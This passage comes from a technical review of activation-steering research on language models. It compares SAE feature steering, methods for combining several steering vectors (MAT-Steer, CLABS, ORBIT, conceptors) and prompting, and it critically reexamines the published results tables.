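Prompting also adds little computation. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) estimates that a 400-token steering prompt adds 0.24% to the computation for each new token in a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of context. A vector adds even less, but the difference is too small to matter much. Reliability is a better reason to add an activation method, since a hostile user can override a prompt with further text.

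### Adding features to a prompt

Jørgensen and Hansen tested features and prompts separately, so their results don't show whether combining them would work better than prompting alone. Adding dense vectors to prompts has produced gains, but these may not carry over to features, because clamping a feature adds less when the prompt has already raised its activation.

If a prompt raises a feature's value from 0 to 60, clamping the feature to 100 adds only 40 units of its direction, and clamping it to 50 subtracts 10 units, which partly reverses the prompt's effect. As with the format vectors of Stolfo and colleagues, combining the prompt with clamping is less likely to overshoot, but the possible gain is also smaller. An experiment would be needed to show how much this affects the generated text.

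A comparison in diffusion language models suggests where a hybrid might help. These models start with masked or scrambled text and refine every position over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained SAEs on four such models and steered them toward positive sentiment, sport as a topic, and a formal or informal style. They added a fixed amount to each selected feature instead of clamping it.

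The table shows results in the two larger models, averaged over the three properties, which were steered one at a time. Control is a classifier's confidence that the text has the target property, and fluency is a judge model's rating from 1 to 5.

| Method | LLaDA-8B control | LLaDA-8B fluency | DREAM-7B control | DREAM-7B fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.1% | 3.56 | 30.8% | 3.75 |
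| Prompt | 63.6% | 3.15 | 54.1% | 3.57 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 52.8% | 3.41 | 95.5% | 2.96 |
| Features, constant strength | 95.0% | 2.56 | 99.5% | 2.05 |
| Features, strength varied over the steps | 84.8% | 2.97 | 98.8% | 2.21 |

Features gave much more control than prompts here, the reverse of AxBench's overall ranking, but they also damaged the text more. Features compared best with prompts in LLaDA with varied strength, where control was 21 points higher and fluency only 0.18 lower. In DREAM, an ordinary vector gave nearly as much control as the features and produced more fluent text.

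The choice of settings explains part of the damage. For each activation method, Zhou and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping text quality within a limit. In DREAM that limit was a perplexity of 100, compared with 8.6 for unsteered text. The prompt was an instruction placed before a neutral opening such as "I think this is", and had no adjustable strength.

Control was 54% to 64% with the prompts, so a second method could have increased it a lot. Combining the prompt with weak feature steering, which the comparison didn't test, might have given more control than the prompt alone and better text than feature steering at full strength. Feature steering also took 5% to 51% longer than normal generation because the SAE has to run at every step, while adding an ordinary vector took almost no extra time.

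### Steering many features for one behaviour

SAEs often split a broad concept into several narrower features. For example, an SAE may have separate features for frustration, profanity and hostile remarks instead of a single feature for anger. Steering with all of them should then work better than steering with one, if researchers can tell which features belong together.

Researchers usually rank features by how much they differ between texts with and without the target behaviour, then steer the top ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four ranking methods in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were making text more positive, making it less toxic, and controlling how the model handles conflicting knowledge. They varied the number of features from 100 to 1,500.

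Success generally rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell. Another test replaced the lower half of the top 100 features with features chosen at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 sets made this way beat the original top 100, so a high rank doesn't guarantee a useful feature.

Their remedy is to add features that resemble the best ones. They take a highly ranked core feature, find its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, and multiply each neighbour's usual weight by its similarity to the core. The total number of features stays the same, so the neighbours replace lower-ranked features.

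The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. Success is a percentage, and fluency is an automatic score based on short word sequences.

| Method | Sentiment success | Sentiment fluency | Detoxification success | Detoxification fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 4.43 | 62.8 | 3.92 |
| CAA | 45.0 | 4.37 | 67.9 | 3.92 |
| Features with the largest difference in means | 59.7 | 3.98 | 80.8 | 3.83 |
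| The same, with neighbours | 62.7 | 3.95 | 85.3 | 3.84 |
| Features that best predict the behaviour | 65.6 | 4.26 | 76.6 | 3.81 |
| The same, with neighbours | 66.9 | 4.26 | 77.8 | 3.83 |

Neighbours raised average success for every ranking method on every task in both models. The gain ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 points and averaged 1.4, while fluency changed by at most 0.04. This is fairly good evidence that a better mixture of features can beat the standard one with about the same fluency. In the larger Gemma3-12B, neighbours helped in all but one case, but mostly by less than 2 points.

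The fluency score is a weak check because it does not detect irrelevant text and barely differs between the steered settings on detoxification. The feature sets did much better than CAA on sentiment, but their text was less fluent, so the methods were not compared at equal quality.

The chosen features also show that the ranking is rough. For detoxification in Gemma-2-2B, the top five included features for strong anger and vulgar language, but also for medical test results and creativity in art and design. The anger feature had relevant neighbours, such as profanity and hostile reactions, but the medical feature's neighbours included punctuation marks and the names of notable people. Adding neighbours to an irrelevant feature can't be expected to help, and Liu and colleagues found larger gains when the ranking was already good.

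These methods combine the selected features into one fixed vector by summing them, weighted by their average values. Steering 100 features this way is therefore the same operation as ordinary activation steering.

### When more features change other properties

Zhou and colleagues measured side effects directly by steering toward positive sentiment with 1 to 50 features. The first percentage in each cell is the classifier's confidence that the text is positive, and the second is its confidence that the text is formal, a trait they did not steer toward.

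| Features | MDLM | SEDD | DREAM-7B | LLaDA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 / 53.3 | 29.0 / 57.7 | 57.7 / 73.5 | 69.1 / 77.8 |
| 1 | 41.5 / 51.0 | 29.0 / 61.5 | 69.5 / 82.5 | 73.5 / 81.5 |
| 5 | 65.0 / 46.0 | 53.5 / 77.5 | 78.0 / 85.0 | 75.0 / 83.5 |
| 20 | 84.0 / 55.5 | 71.5 / 90.0 | 82.5 / 92.5 | 80.0 / 82.0 |
| 50 | 92.0 / 67.0 | 88.5 / 94.5 | 89.5 / 91.5 | 78.0 / 84.5 |

Zhou and colleagues used 20 features in their other experiments because sentiment control was already strong, at 71% to 84%, and they considered the interference modest. They warn against using 50 by citing SEDD, where formality rose from 57.7% to 94.5%. But SEDD's formality had already reached 90.0% with 20 features, so most of the interference was present by then. Going from 20 to 50 added only 4.5 points of formality, along with 17 points of positive sentiment. MDLM supports their argument better, since its formality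 hardly changed up to 20 features and then rose by 11.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues note that positive sentiment and formality are correlated in ordinary text, so some of this shift may be unavoidable. Adding features also made the steering stronger, because each feature kept the same strength setting. If all the features pushed equally far in perpendicular directions, 50 features would move the model's activations 58% farther than 20 would. A fairer test would lower the strength as the number of features grows and measure text quality at each step. The reported results for this test include neither fluency nor perplexity.

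The same study steered for two or three properties at once, using 20 features for each. The feature sets had little overlap, but their effects evidently weren't separate, since combining them reduced both control and quality. In LLaDA at constant strength, average control fell from 95.0% for single properties to 84.1% for combinations, and fluency fell from 2.56 to 2.20.

In DREAM, control stayed above 95% for the combinations, but fluency was only 1.69 at constant strength. One passage steered to be positive, informal and about sport began "a match in 3 final the all match good there time time". The classifiers still labelled it positive and about sport with full confidence, and informal with 77% confidence.

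### Building a vector from a feature's effects

Steering with an SAE feature's direction may not produce the concept the feature is named for. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) describe a Gemma-2-2B feature that is active on the names of months when they follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it makes the model write the digits of years, which often come next in such dates.

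Their method, SAE-targeted steering, starts from what a vector does to the text. They generate passages with and without the vector, run both sets of passages through the unsteered model, and record the average change in every SAE feature. They repeated this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula to the results:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector of length 1, ŷ is the predicted change in each feature, M is a table of fitted weights, and b is the part of the change that doesn't depend on x. Column Mⱼ of the table is the direction predicted to raise feature j the most. The vector for feature j is

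s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

which they then scale to length 1. The first term pushes toward the target feature. The second subtracts the direction associated with the constant changes in b, which include changes in features for repeated patterns and for the start of a text.

Suppose a toy model's activations have two dimensions, Mⱼ is (3, 4) and Mb is (2, 0). Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.4, 0.8), and scaling that to length 1 gives about (−0.45, 0.89). The final vector still pushes toward the target but now points away from the constant changes.

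The formula accounts for side effects even though Mⱼ concerns only one feature, because Chalnev and colleagues measured each vector's effects at the strength that raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.5. A direction that disrupts many features reaches this limit at a low strength, so its recorded effect on the target is smaller. Mⱼ therefore favours directions that raise the target feature a lot for a given rise in cross-entropy. They also tried solving for a vector that raises the target while leaving other features unchanged, but it scored 0.12 on average, compared with 0.36 for their method.

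These scores come from nine topics, with 256 continuations of the words "I think" for each. Each score is the product of a judge model's ratings for control and coherence, both scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives each method's best score across all strengths.

| Model and topic | CAA | SAE feature | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, London | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, weddings | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
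| Gemma-2-2B, Christianity | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, average of nine topics | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B, average of nine topics | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

In the smaller model, the targeted vector scored nearly three times as high as the plain feature on average and beat both alternatives on seven topics. Unsteered text had a coherence of only 0.64, so a score of 0.54 for London is close to what could be expected from perfect control. With the targeted vector, control exceeded 0.9 for London, but for weddings it peaked at about 0.75 and fell at higher strengths.

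The targeted vector's lead is less general in the larger model, where it depends on London, weddings and praise. On the other six topics, CAA averaged 0.30 and the targeted vector 0.28. London is still a useful example of combining features. The larger model's SAE had no feature for London alone, so the researchers combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. With this mixture, the targeted vector scored 0.31, compared with 0.11 for the plain features and 0.07 for CAA.

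The judge may have overrated the targeted vectors. Their coherence scores at first rose with strength, from 0.64 to about 0.71, although one would expect them to fall. Steering with the correction −Mb alone produced a similar rise, and at a strength of 100 nearly every passage contained a proper noun. Chalnev and colleagues suspect the judge may prefer text with names in it. They also gave the target direction and the correction equal weight in every experiment, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

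### Optimising feature values

Later methods choose values for many features together. Feature Guided Activation Additions (2025) combines CAA with SAE-targeted steering by optimising over features, according to *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026). The 2026 paper's own method works on attention queries, the vectors that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For each input separately, it moves the queries' SAE features step by step toward their average values on examples of the target behaviour and away from their averages for other behaviours.

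For comparison, they ran the same optimisation directly on the queries, without an SAE, and also tried adding a fixed direction built from the features. In one task, the model had to find the shortest, safest or longest path through a grid. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B, which they had fine-tuned to write paths in the right format.

| Method | Shortest | Safest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
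| Worked examples in the prompt | 29.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| CAA | 53.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Fixed direction built from SAE features | 54.8% | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| Optimisation without an SAE | 54.0% | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| Optimisation of SAE features | 55.5% | 15.2% | 8.4% |

CAA acts on the residual stream, while the last three methods in the table act on the queries. In Qwen, the fixed direction did nearly as well as either kind of optimisation, so most of the gain over CAA on the harder goals came without optimising for each input. Acting on the queries may explain much of that gain. Optimising features instead of the queries themselves added at most 1.5 points in any of the three models tested. Features helped more with the style of feedback on programming exercises, where the goal was feedback at one of six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. Optimisation succeeded in 25.4% of these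 cases with features and 21.1% without, compared with 22.2% for CAA and 17.1% for the fixed direction, as judged by GPT-4o. The prompts in the grid task were a weak baseline because the 512-token context left little room for examples.

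## Methods designed to reduce interference

Researchers have tried to keep combined steering vectors from weakening one another by steering only some tokens, controlling how far each vector moves the activation, or replacing addition with another operation. In the researchers' own tests, these methods usually beat plain addition. Some also beat it when steering a single behaviour, where no other vector can interfere, so reduced interference can't explain all of the improvement.

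### Learning which tokens to steer

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced MAT-Steer, which gives every behaviour its own vector and its own gate. A gate is a small learned function that sets the strength of the vector separately for each token. The software replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + Σ gₜ(h)·vₜ, where gₜ(h) = σ(wₜ·h + bₜ)

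Here vₜ is the vector for behaviour t, wₜ and bₜ are learned, and σ keeps the gate between 0 and 1. If an insulting token has a toxicity gate of 0.9 and a bias gate of 0.1, it receives 0.9 times the toxicity vector and 0.1 times the bias vector. A word such as "the" should receive almost nothing from either. The software then rescales the activation to its original length. It steers the tokens of the user's question but not those of the answer.

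Nguyen and colleagues train the vectors and gates together on examples of good and bad answers. The main objective is to make the distribution of steered activations from bad answers resemble the distribution from good answers, so the training data don't need a good and a bad answer to the same question. They add three penalties: one discourages steering on good answers, another keeps most gates nearly closed on bad answers, and the third is the squared cosine between each pair of vectors. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the third penalty, while a pair with a cosine of 0.1 adds only 0.01, so training mostly separates the vectors that overlap a lot.

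The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias. LITO is a later relative of Inference-Time Intervention.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 55.3% | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| LITO | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
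| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Worked examples and MAT-Steer | 62.7% | 58.3% | 63.5% |

The hybrid in the last row, which combines MAT-Steer with worked examples, beat both of its parts on every test. Adding MAT-Steer to the examples raised accuracy by about 7 points on each test, while adding the examples to MAT-Steer raised it by only 0.7 points on truthfulness and toxicity and 3.2 on bias. If the two effects had added in log-odds, the hybrid would have scored 66.9%, 60.6% and 64.7%. It scored somewhat lower on all three.

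Choosing where to steer seems to matter more than keeping the vectors from overlapping. Removing the overlap penalty lowered the truthfulness score by 2.3 points, while removing the penalty for steering good answers lowered it by 4.6 and removing the one that keeps gates closed lowered it by 3.9. On new text, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 for toxic samples and 0.08 for neutral ones, and steering turned 86% of the toxic samples neutral.

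Nguyen and colleagues also compared the gates with steering random tokens, only the last token, or every token. MAT-Steer did best, but the comparison is unreliable because they seem to have mixed up two models. The unsteered scores match those they report elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, while the MAT-Steer scores match those for Llama.

The researchers tested free-text answers on prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4o rated each answer on the same five scales, and the answer with the higher average won. MAT-Steer won 71.6% of comparisons with Inference-Time Intervention and 55.8% of those with LITO. Its margin over Inference-Time Intervention grew by 9 points as the number of properties rose from one to four, which is what we would expect if the method reduces interference. But higher ratings for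 complexity and verbosity also raise the average, so an answer can win by being longer.

The effect on coherence is hard to judge because it can't be separated from that average. The separate "fluency" test was mostly a test of truthfulness, since it measured whether an answer's wording was closer to a correct reference than to an incorrect one.

### Adjusting the strength during generation

MAT-Steer sets its gates based on the question, while other methods adjust the steering as the model writes. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) reports that, with ordinary vectors, the steering needed to maintain a property throughout a long answer harmed fluency, and different properties needed different strengths. The paper's method recalculates each vector's strength at every step from the expected effect of steering, so it steers less toward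 properties the text already shows and more toward those still missing. According to the paper, this gave the best balance of control and fluency among the strategies it compared.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *Right Token, Right Time*. They kept the direction and strength fixed and varied only which tokens they steered, which isolates the effect of that choice. But they steered only one behaviour at a time, so their results don't measure interference between vectors.

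Their simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each activation h already points toward the behaviour by taking its dot product with u, a direction built from SAE features. It steers the token if h·u is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that the gate steers a chosen share of tokens. CFP can't distinguish a momentary dip in h·u from a longer drift away from the behaviour.

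Their other gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a memory. Let e be how far the current token falls short of a target level, measured in standard deviations. The gate keeps a running average ē of recent shortfalls and steers the token with probability p:

ē = (1 − β)·ē_previous + β·e

p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

The software limits p to between 0 and 1. The parameter β sets how quickly old tokens lose influence, and p₀, κ₁ and κ₂ are constants. As an invented example, suppose β = 0.5, p₀ = 0.2, κ₁ = 0.1 and κ₂ = 0.3, and three tokens in a row each fall one standard deviation short. The probability of steering is then 45% on the first token, 53% on the second and 56% on the third, so a lasting drift receives more steering than a single dip.

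Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reduce toxicity or to induce fear or sadness. When they could steer only a small share of tokens, steering the tokens chosen by the two gates had two to three times the effect of steering random tokens. For fear and sadness, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect by steering about half the tokens.

They also checked whether the direction for reducing toxicity made Gemma worse at following ordinary instructions. Two judge models compared each steered answer with the unsteered one, so a figure above 50% means the judge usually preferred the steered answer.

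| Setting | Perplexity | Preferred by GPT-5-mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | – | – |
| Prompt | 23.5 | 42.4% | 46.3% |
| Every token | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Random half of tokens | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Half chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Half chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

The choice of tokens clearly matters, since the methods in the last three rows steer the same number of tokens with the same strength. With this share of tokens steered, the memory made little difference.

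The advantage over steering every token is less certain, because the study used the same strength per token there too. Steering every token at half strength would give the same total push as steering half of them at full strength, but under the α² law for small pushes, it would raise cross-entropy half as much. A fair test of the gates would include this weaker constant vector. The prompt was probably a weak baseline as well, because although the researchers refined it over several rounds, they describe both models as base models, which usually follow instructions less reliably than chat models.

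### Setting a behaviour to a chosen level

A vector overshoots when it adds a fixed amount to an activation that already shows the behaviour. Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by setting the activation to a chosen level. For a vector u of length 1, the software computes

h′ = h + [u·(t − h)]u

where t is a point between the average activation for examples with the behaviour and the average for examples without it. Stolfo and colleagues used much the same rule for formatting instructions. Ogasawara and colleagues also limit each vector to the range of strengths over which its effect rises steadily.

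When two behaviours with overlapping directions are set one after the other, the second gets its intended value, but setting it can change the first. Suppose the directions are u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and the activation starts at (0, 0). Setting the first behaviour to 2 moves the activation to (2, 0). Setting the second to 0 then moves it to (0.72, −0.96), which lowers the first from 2 to 0.72.

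To remove this dependence on order, Ogasawara and colleagues write the activation as

h = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r

where r is perpendicular to both vectors. They then set z₁ and z₂, which can change independently, and leave r alone. In the example, they would set z₁ to 2 and z₂ to 0 and reach (2, 0) in either order. They call this orthogonalising, but a change in z₁ still moves the activation along u₁. At (2, 0) the activation still extends 1.6 along u₂, so a later layer that reads the second behaviour along u₂ would still detect it. The method changes the size of each move and not its direction.

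The main tests of the method used Llama 2 7B Chat with fixed answers. The table shows how much a second vector disturbed the measured behaviour, averaged over ten combinations whose vectors had cosine similarities between 0.62 and 0.87.

| Method | Disturbance |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 |
| Setting levels, measured behaviour first | 0.98 |
| Setting levels, measured behaviour second | 0.36 |
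| Setting levels, orthogonalised | 0.83 |

The improvement comes from setting levels. Without orthogonalising, disturbance averaged 0.67 across the two orders, lower than with it, so orthogonalising spread the disturbance evenly between the two behaviours but did not reduce the total. For wealth seeking and myopia, whose vectors were already nearly perpendicular, disturbance fell from 0.57 to about 0.22 with or without orthogonalising.

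Another measure was the range over which the first behaviour could still move while the second vector was active. When the second vector was subtracted, setting levels instead of adding vectors roughly doubled this range, from 1.55 to 3.22, and orthogonalising did not increase it further. When the second vector was added, the range was 1.79 with plain addition, 3.04 with levels and 3.51 with orthogonalised levels. Orthogonalising therefore helps in some cases, but less than setting levels does.

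The orthogonalised methods only partly restored warmth in the warm but unsycophantic assistant. They raised the share of warm answers from 30% with plain addition to 42% or 43%, without increasing sycophancy, but this was still well below the unsteered model's 61.5%. Ogasawara and colleagues found roughly similar results when a judge model rated free text for some of the other behaviours. Their main measures don't cover coherence.

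### Rotating activations with ORBIT

*ORBIT* introduces a method of the same name that rotates activations. For each behaviour, it takes the difference-of-means direction uₖ and a second direction that captures how individual examples vary around that average. It combines these directions for all the behaviours into one subspace and splits every activation into a part inside the subspace, s, and a part outside it, r. It then calculates

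gₖ = max(0, −h·uₖ)

t = Σ gₖuₖ, scaled to length 1

h′ = ‖s‖t + r

The gate gₖ is positive only if the token points away from behaviour k, and it grows the further away the token points. The target t gives the most weight to the behaviours that the token points away from most. The rotation turns s to point in the direction of t without changing the length of s, and it doesn't change r. If no gate is positive, s also stays the same.

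Under the paper's equations, the gates preserve a token only if it opposes none of the target behaviours, although the paper presents them as a way to preserve tokens that already show the desired behaviour. In an example with two perpendicular behaviours and no extra directions, a token at (−3, −4) opposes both. Its gates are 3 and 4, so t is (0.6, 0.8) and the token moves to (3, 4). A token at (−3, 4) opposes only the first behaviour, so t is (1, 0) and the token moves to (5, 0). This corrects the first behaviour but reduces the token's component along the second from 4 to 0.

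After the rotation, an optional boost adds a vector for each behaviour whose gate is open. The boost produces much of the effect. For pairs of personality traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score was about 1.7 out of 10 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but cut coherence from 82 to 57, so ORBIT has the usual trade-off between steering strength and coherence.

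*ORBIT* compares the method with summed CAA vectors in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on two benchmarks. One covers five tones, such as concise and expert, and the other covers 13 personality traits. The main experiments used five of those traits, including empathy, humour and deception. For CAA, the researchers tuned the layer and used the largest strength that kept the text coherent. GPT-4o-mini rated each behaviour from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100. The table averages the published scores across the three models, and each gain is relative to no steering.

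| Behaviours steered | Gain, CAA | Gain, ORBIT | Coherence, CAA | Coherence, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 2.22 | 2.51 | 87.1 | 88.0 |
| Two tones | 0.76 | 1.12 | 85.9 | 87.9 |
| Three tones | 0.42 | 0.48 | 85.8 | 86.7 |
| One trait | 1.22 | 2.09 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Two traits | 0.45 | 1.91 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| Three traits | 0.27 | 1.73 | 87.3 | 89.1 |

When steering three traits at once, ORBIT kept 83% of its gain from steering one, while CAA kept 22%, which is good evidence that ORBIT causes less interference. On tones, both methods kept only 19%. The tone percentages are rough because the judge rated unsteered answers at about 3.9 for one tone and 5.2 for three, although each tone appeared equally often. The higher starting point left less room for a gain with three tones.

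ORBIT's lead on single traits must have another cause, probably that it acts at every layer, while the CAA vectors acted at one. Heyman and Vandeputte found that trained constant vectors also did far better when applied at all layers. *ORBIT* suggests a similar explanation, since a rotation preserves the activation's length and can therefore be repeated at many layers without the pushes accumulating.

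To isolate the effect of the shared subspace, the ORBIT paper also combined separate rotations for each behaviour by summing them, averaging them or applying them in sequence. For empathy and sycophancy, none of these raised sycophancy above 2.0, while ORBIT reached 3.4. For concise and expert tones, whose vectors point in partly opposite directions, the best alternative averaged 6.91 and ORBIT averaged 7.03, up from 6.63 without steering. ORBIT should have helped most with this second pair, but it beat the best alternative by only 0.12.

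### Geometric gain

An average score can rise while one of the targeted behaviours gets weaker. *ORBIT* therefore also reports a measure called geometric gain. If Δₖ is the change in behaviour k and K is the number of behaviours, its size is

M = (|Δ₁| × |Δ₂| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents errors at zero. The geometric gain is M if every behaviour improved and −M otherwise. Gains of 4 and 1 give a value of 2, while gains of 2.5 and 2.5 give 2.5, so the measure rewards balance. A gain of 4 with a loss of 1 gives −2.

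The measure is strict, but once one behaviour has weakened, a larger gain in the other makes the score worse. For example, a gain of 1 with a loss of 1 gives −1, while a gain of 4 with the same loss gives −2.

ORBIT's geometric gain was positive in all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and number of behaviours, and CAA's was positive in 15. These averages can be positive even when some behaviours get worse. With three tones in Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT's geometric gain was 0.02, but the weakest tone fell by an average of 0.99.

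Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Geometric gain should equal ordinary gain when only one trait is targeted, but for single traits in Llama-3.2-3B, the average score rose by 2.56 while the reported geometric gain is 4.36. For pairs of traits in that model, the text of *ORBIT* states that 57% of targeted traits improved per answer, while its table gives 81%. ORBIT leads on either figure, and a second judge model ranked the methods the same way for two and three traits in Qwen, so the size of ORBIT's lead is more in doubt than whether it leads.

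### Replacing addition

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, multiply the activation by a matrix instead of adding a vector. They record activations on examples of a task and compute their correlation matrix R, which describes the directions in which those activations are large. The conceptor C and the steered activation are

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

h′ = βCh

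where I is the identity matrix, β sets the overall scale, and a is a setting called the aperture. The conceptor keeps most of the activation in directions that matter for the task and shrinks the rest. With the aperture of 0.1 that worked best, it keeps 80% in a direction where the squared activations average 400, and 50% where they average 100.

Conceptors can be joined with the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. To steer toward two tasks at once, Postmus and Abreu use

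C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If one conceptor keeps 80% of the activation in some direction and the other keeps 50%, the combination keeps 44%. If they keep 80% and 10%, it keeps just under 10%. The combination therefore mainly keeps the directions that both tasks use, whereas averaging two vectors keeps half of each, including the parts that only one task uses.

The experiments used simple word tasks in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. With a single conceptor, the model gave the right antonym 52% of the time, compared with 31% for the best version of a single vector. Postmus and Abreu then tested three composite tasks, such as translating an English word into French and giving its antonym, and found that conceptors joined with the AND operation did better than averaged vectors. Because they tuned the strength of each method at every layer, the loss of strength from averaging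 can't explain the result. But single conceptors were already much better than single vectors, so the AND operation may explain only part of the advantage.

They also built a single vector for each composite task directly from examples of that task. The joined conceptors beat these vectors on only one of the three tasks. A single intervention may therefore do just as well when examples of the exact combination are available. The answers were too short to test coherence.

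K-Steering, which Oozeer and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one small neural network to recognise all the target behaviours in an activation. At run time, the software moves the activation in a direction that raises the network's scores for the chosen behaviours. That direction depends on the current activation, so it can follow curved boundaries that a fixed vector would miss. In *ORBIT*'s tests, K-Steering raised the average score for two traits by only 0.03 to 0.13 points. It had no effect with a single tone in Qwen, which suggests a poor setup for this model more than a failure to combine behaviours.

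Radevski and colleagues train steering tokens along with an explicit operator for combining them. *ORBIT* notes that learned methods like this need retraining when the set of behaviours changes, whereas vectors, conceptors and rotations need only new examples.

### When rival developers run the tests

Developers want their own method to do well, and they usually know best how to tune it. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, searched for the best penalty weights for MAT-Steer but ran the earlier intervention methods with the settings from those methods' original papers. Tests by the developers of competing methods are a useful check, although those developers also want their own methods to do well.

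MAT-Steer did poorly in one such test. *ORBIT* trained MAT-Steer on HelpSteer, using the method's published code, and applied it to Llama 3 8B to make answers more helpful, more coherent and less verbose. GPT-4o rated 500 answers from 0 to 4. MSRS is another method trained to steer several behaviours.

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
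| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT, without the boost | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

MAT-Steer scored worse than no steering on all three measures, although it had won most comparisons on HelpSteer prompts in its own paper. The different scoring may explain part of this, because the original test rewarded verbosity and this one penalised it, but it can't explain the losses in helpfulness and coherence. The ORBIT team also chose MAT-Steer's steering strength, using 48 of the 500 test prompts, and a more thorough search might have found a better one. ORBIT's own gains were small, and it left helpfulness nearly unchanged.

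Ogasawara and colleagues tried to repeat MAT-Steer's tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias but couldn't fully reproduce the data split or adapt the code, so they compared their results with the published ones. Their unsteered model, a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, already scored 89% on toxicity, while the base model in the MAT-Steer paper scored 48%. Gains from such different starting points are weak evidence of which method is better.

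Among the paper's own variants, plain addition scored below the unsteered model on all three tests, even with tuned ranges. Setting levels scored 84% on truthfulness, 96% on toxicity and 72% on bias. Adding the orthogonalising step, which was meant to reduce interference, lowered these scores to 78.5%, 95% and 69.5%.

Beating plain addition is also weak evidence that combining vectors is worthwhile. Neither the ORBIT comparisons nor the main experiments of Ogasawara and colleagues include a prompt that asks for the same behaviours. The ORBIT researchers had already used such prompts, as system prompts, to make the same models write in each tone, and built the steering directions from the results.
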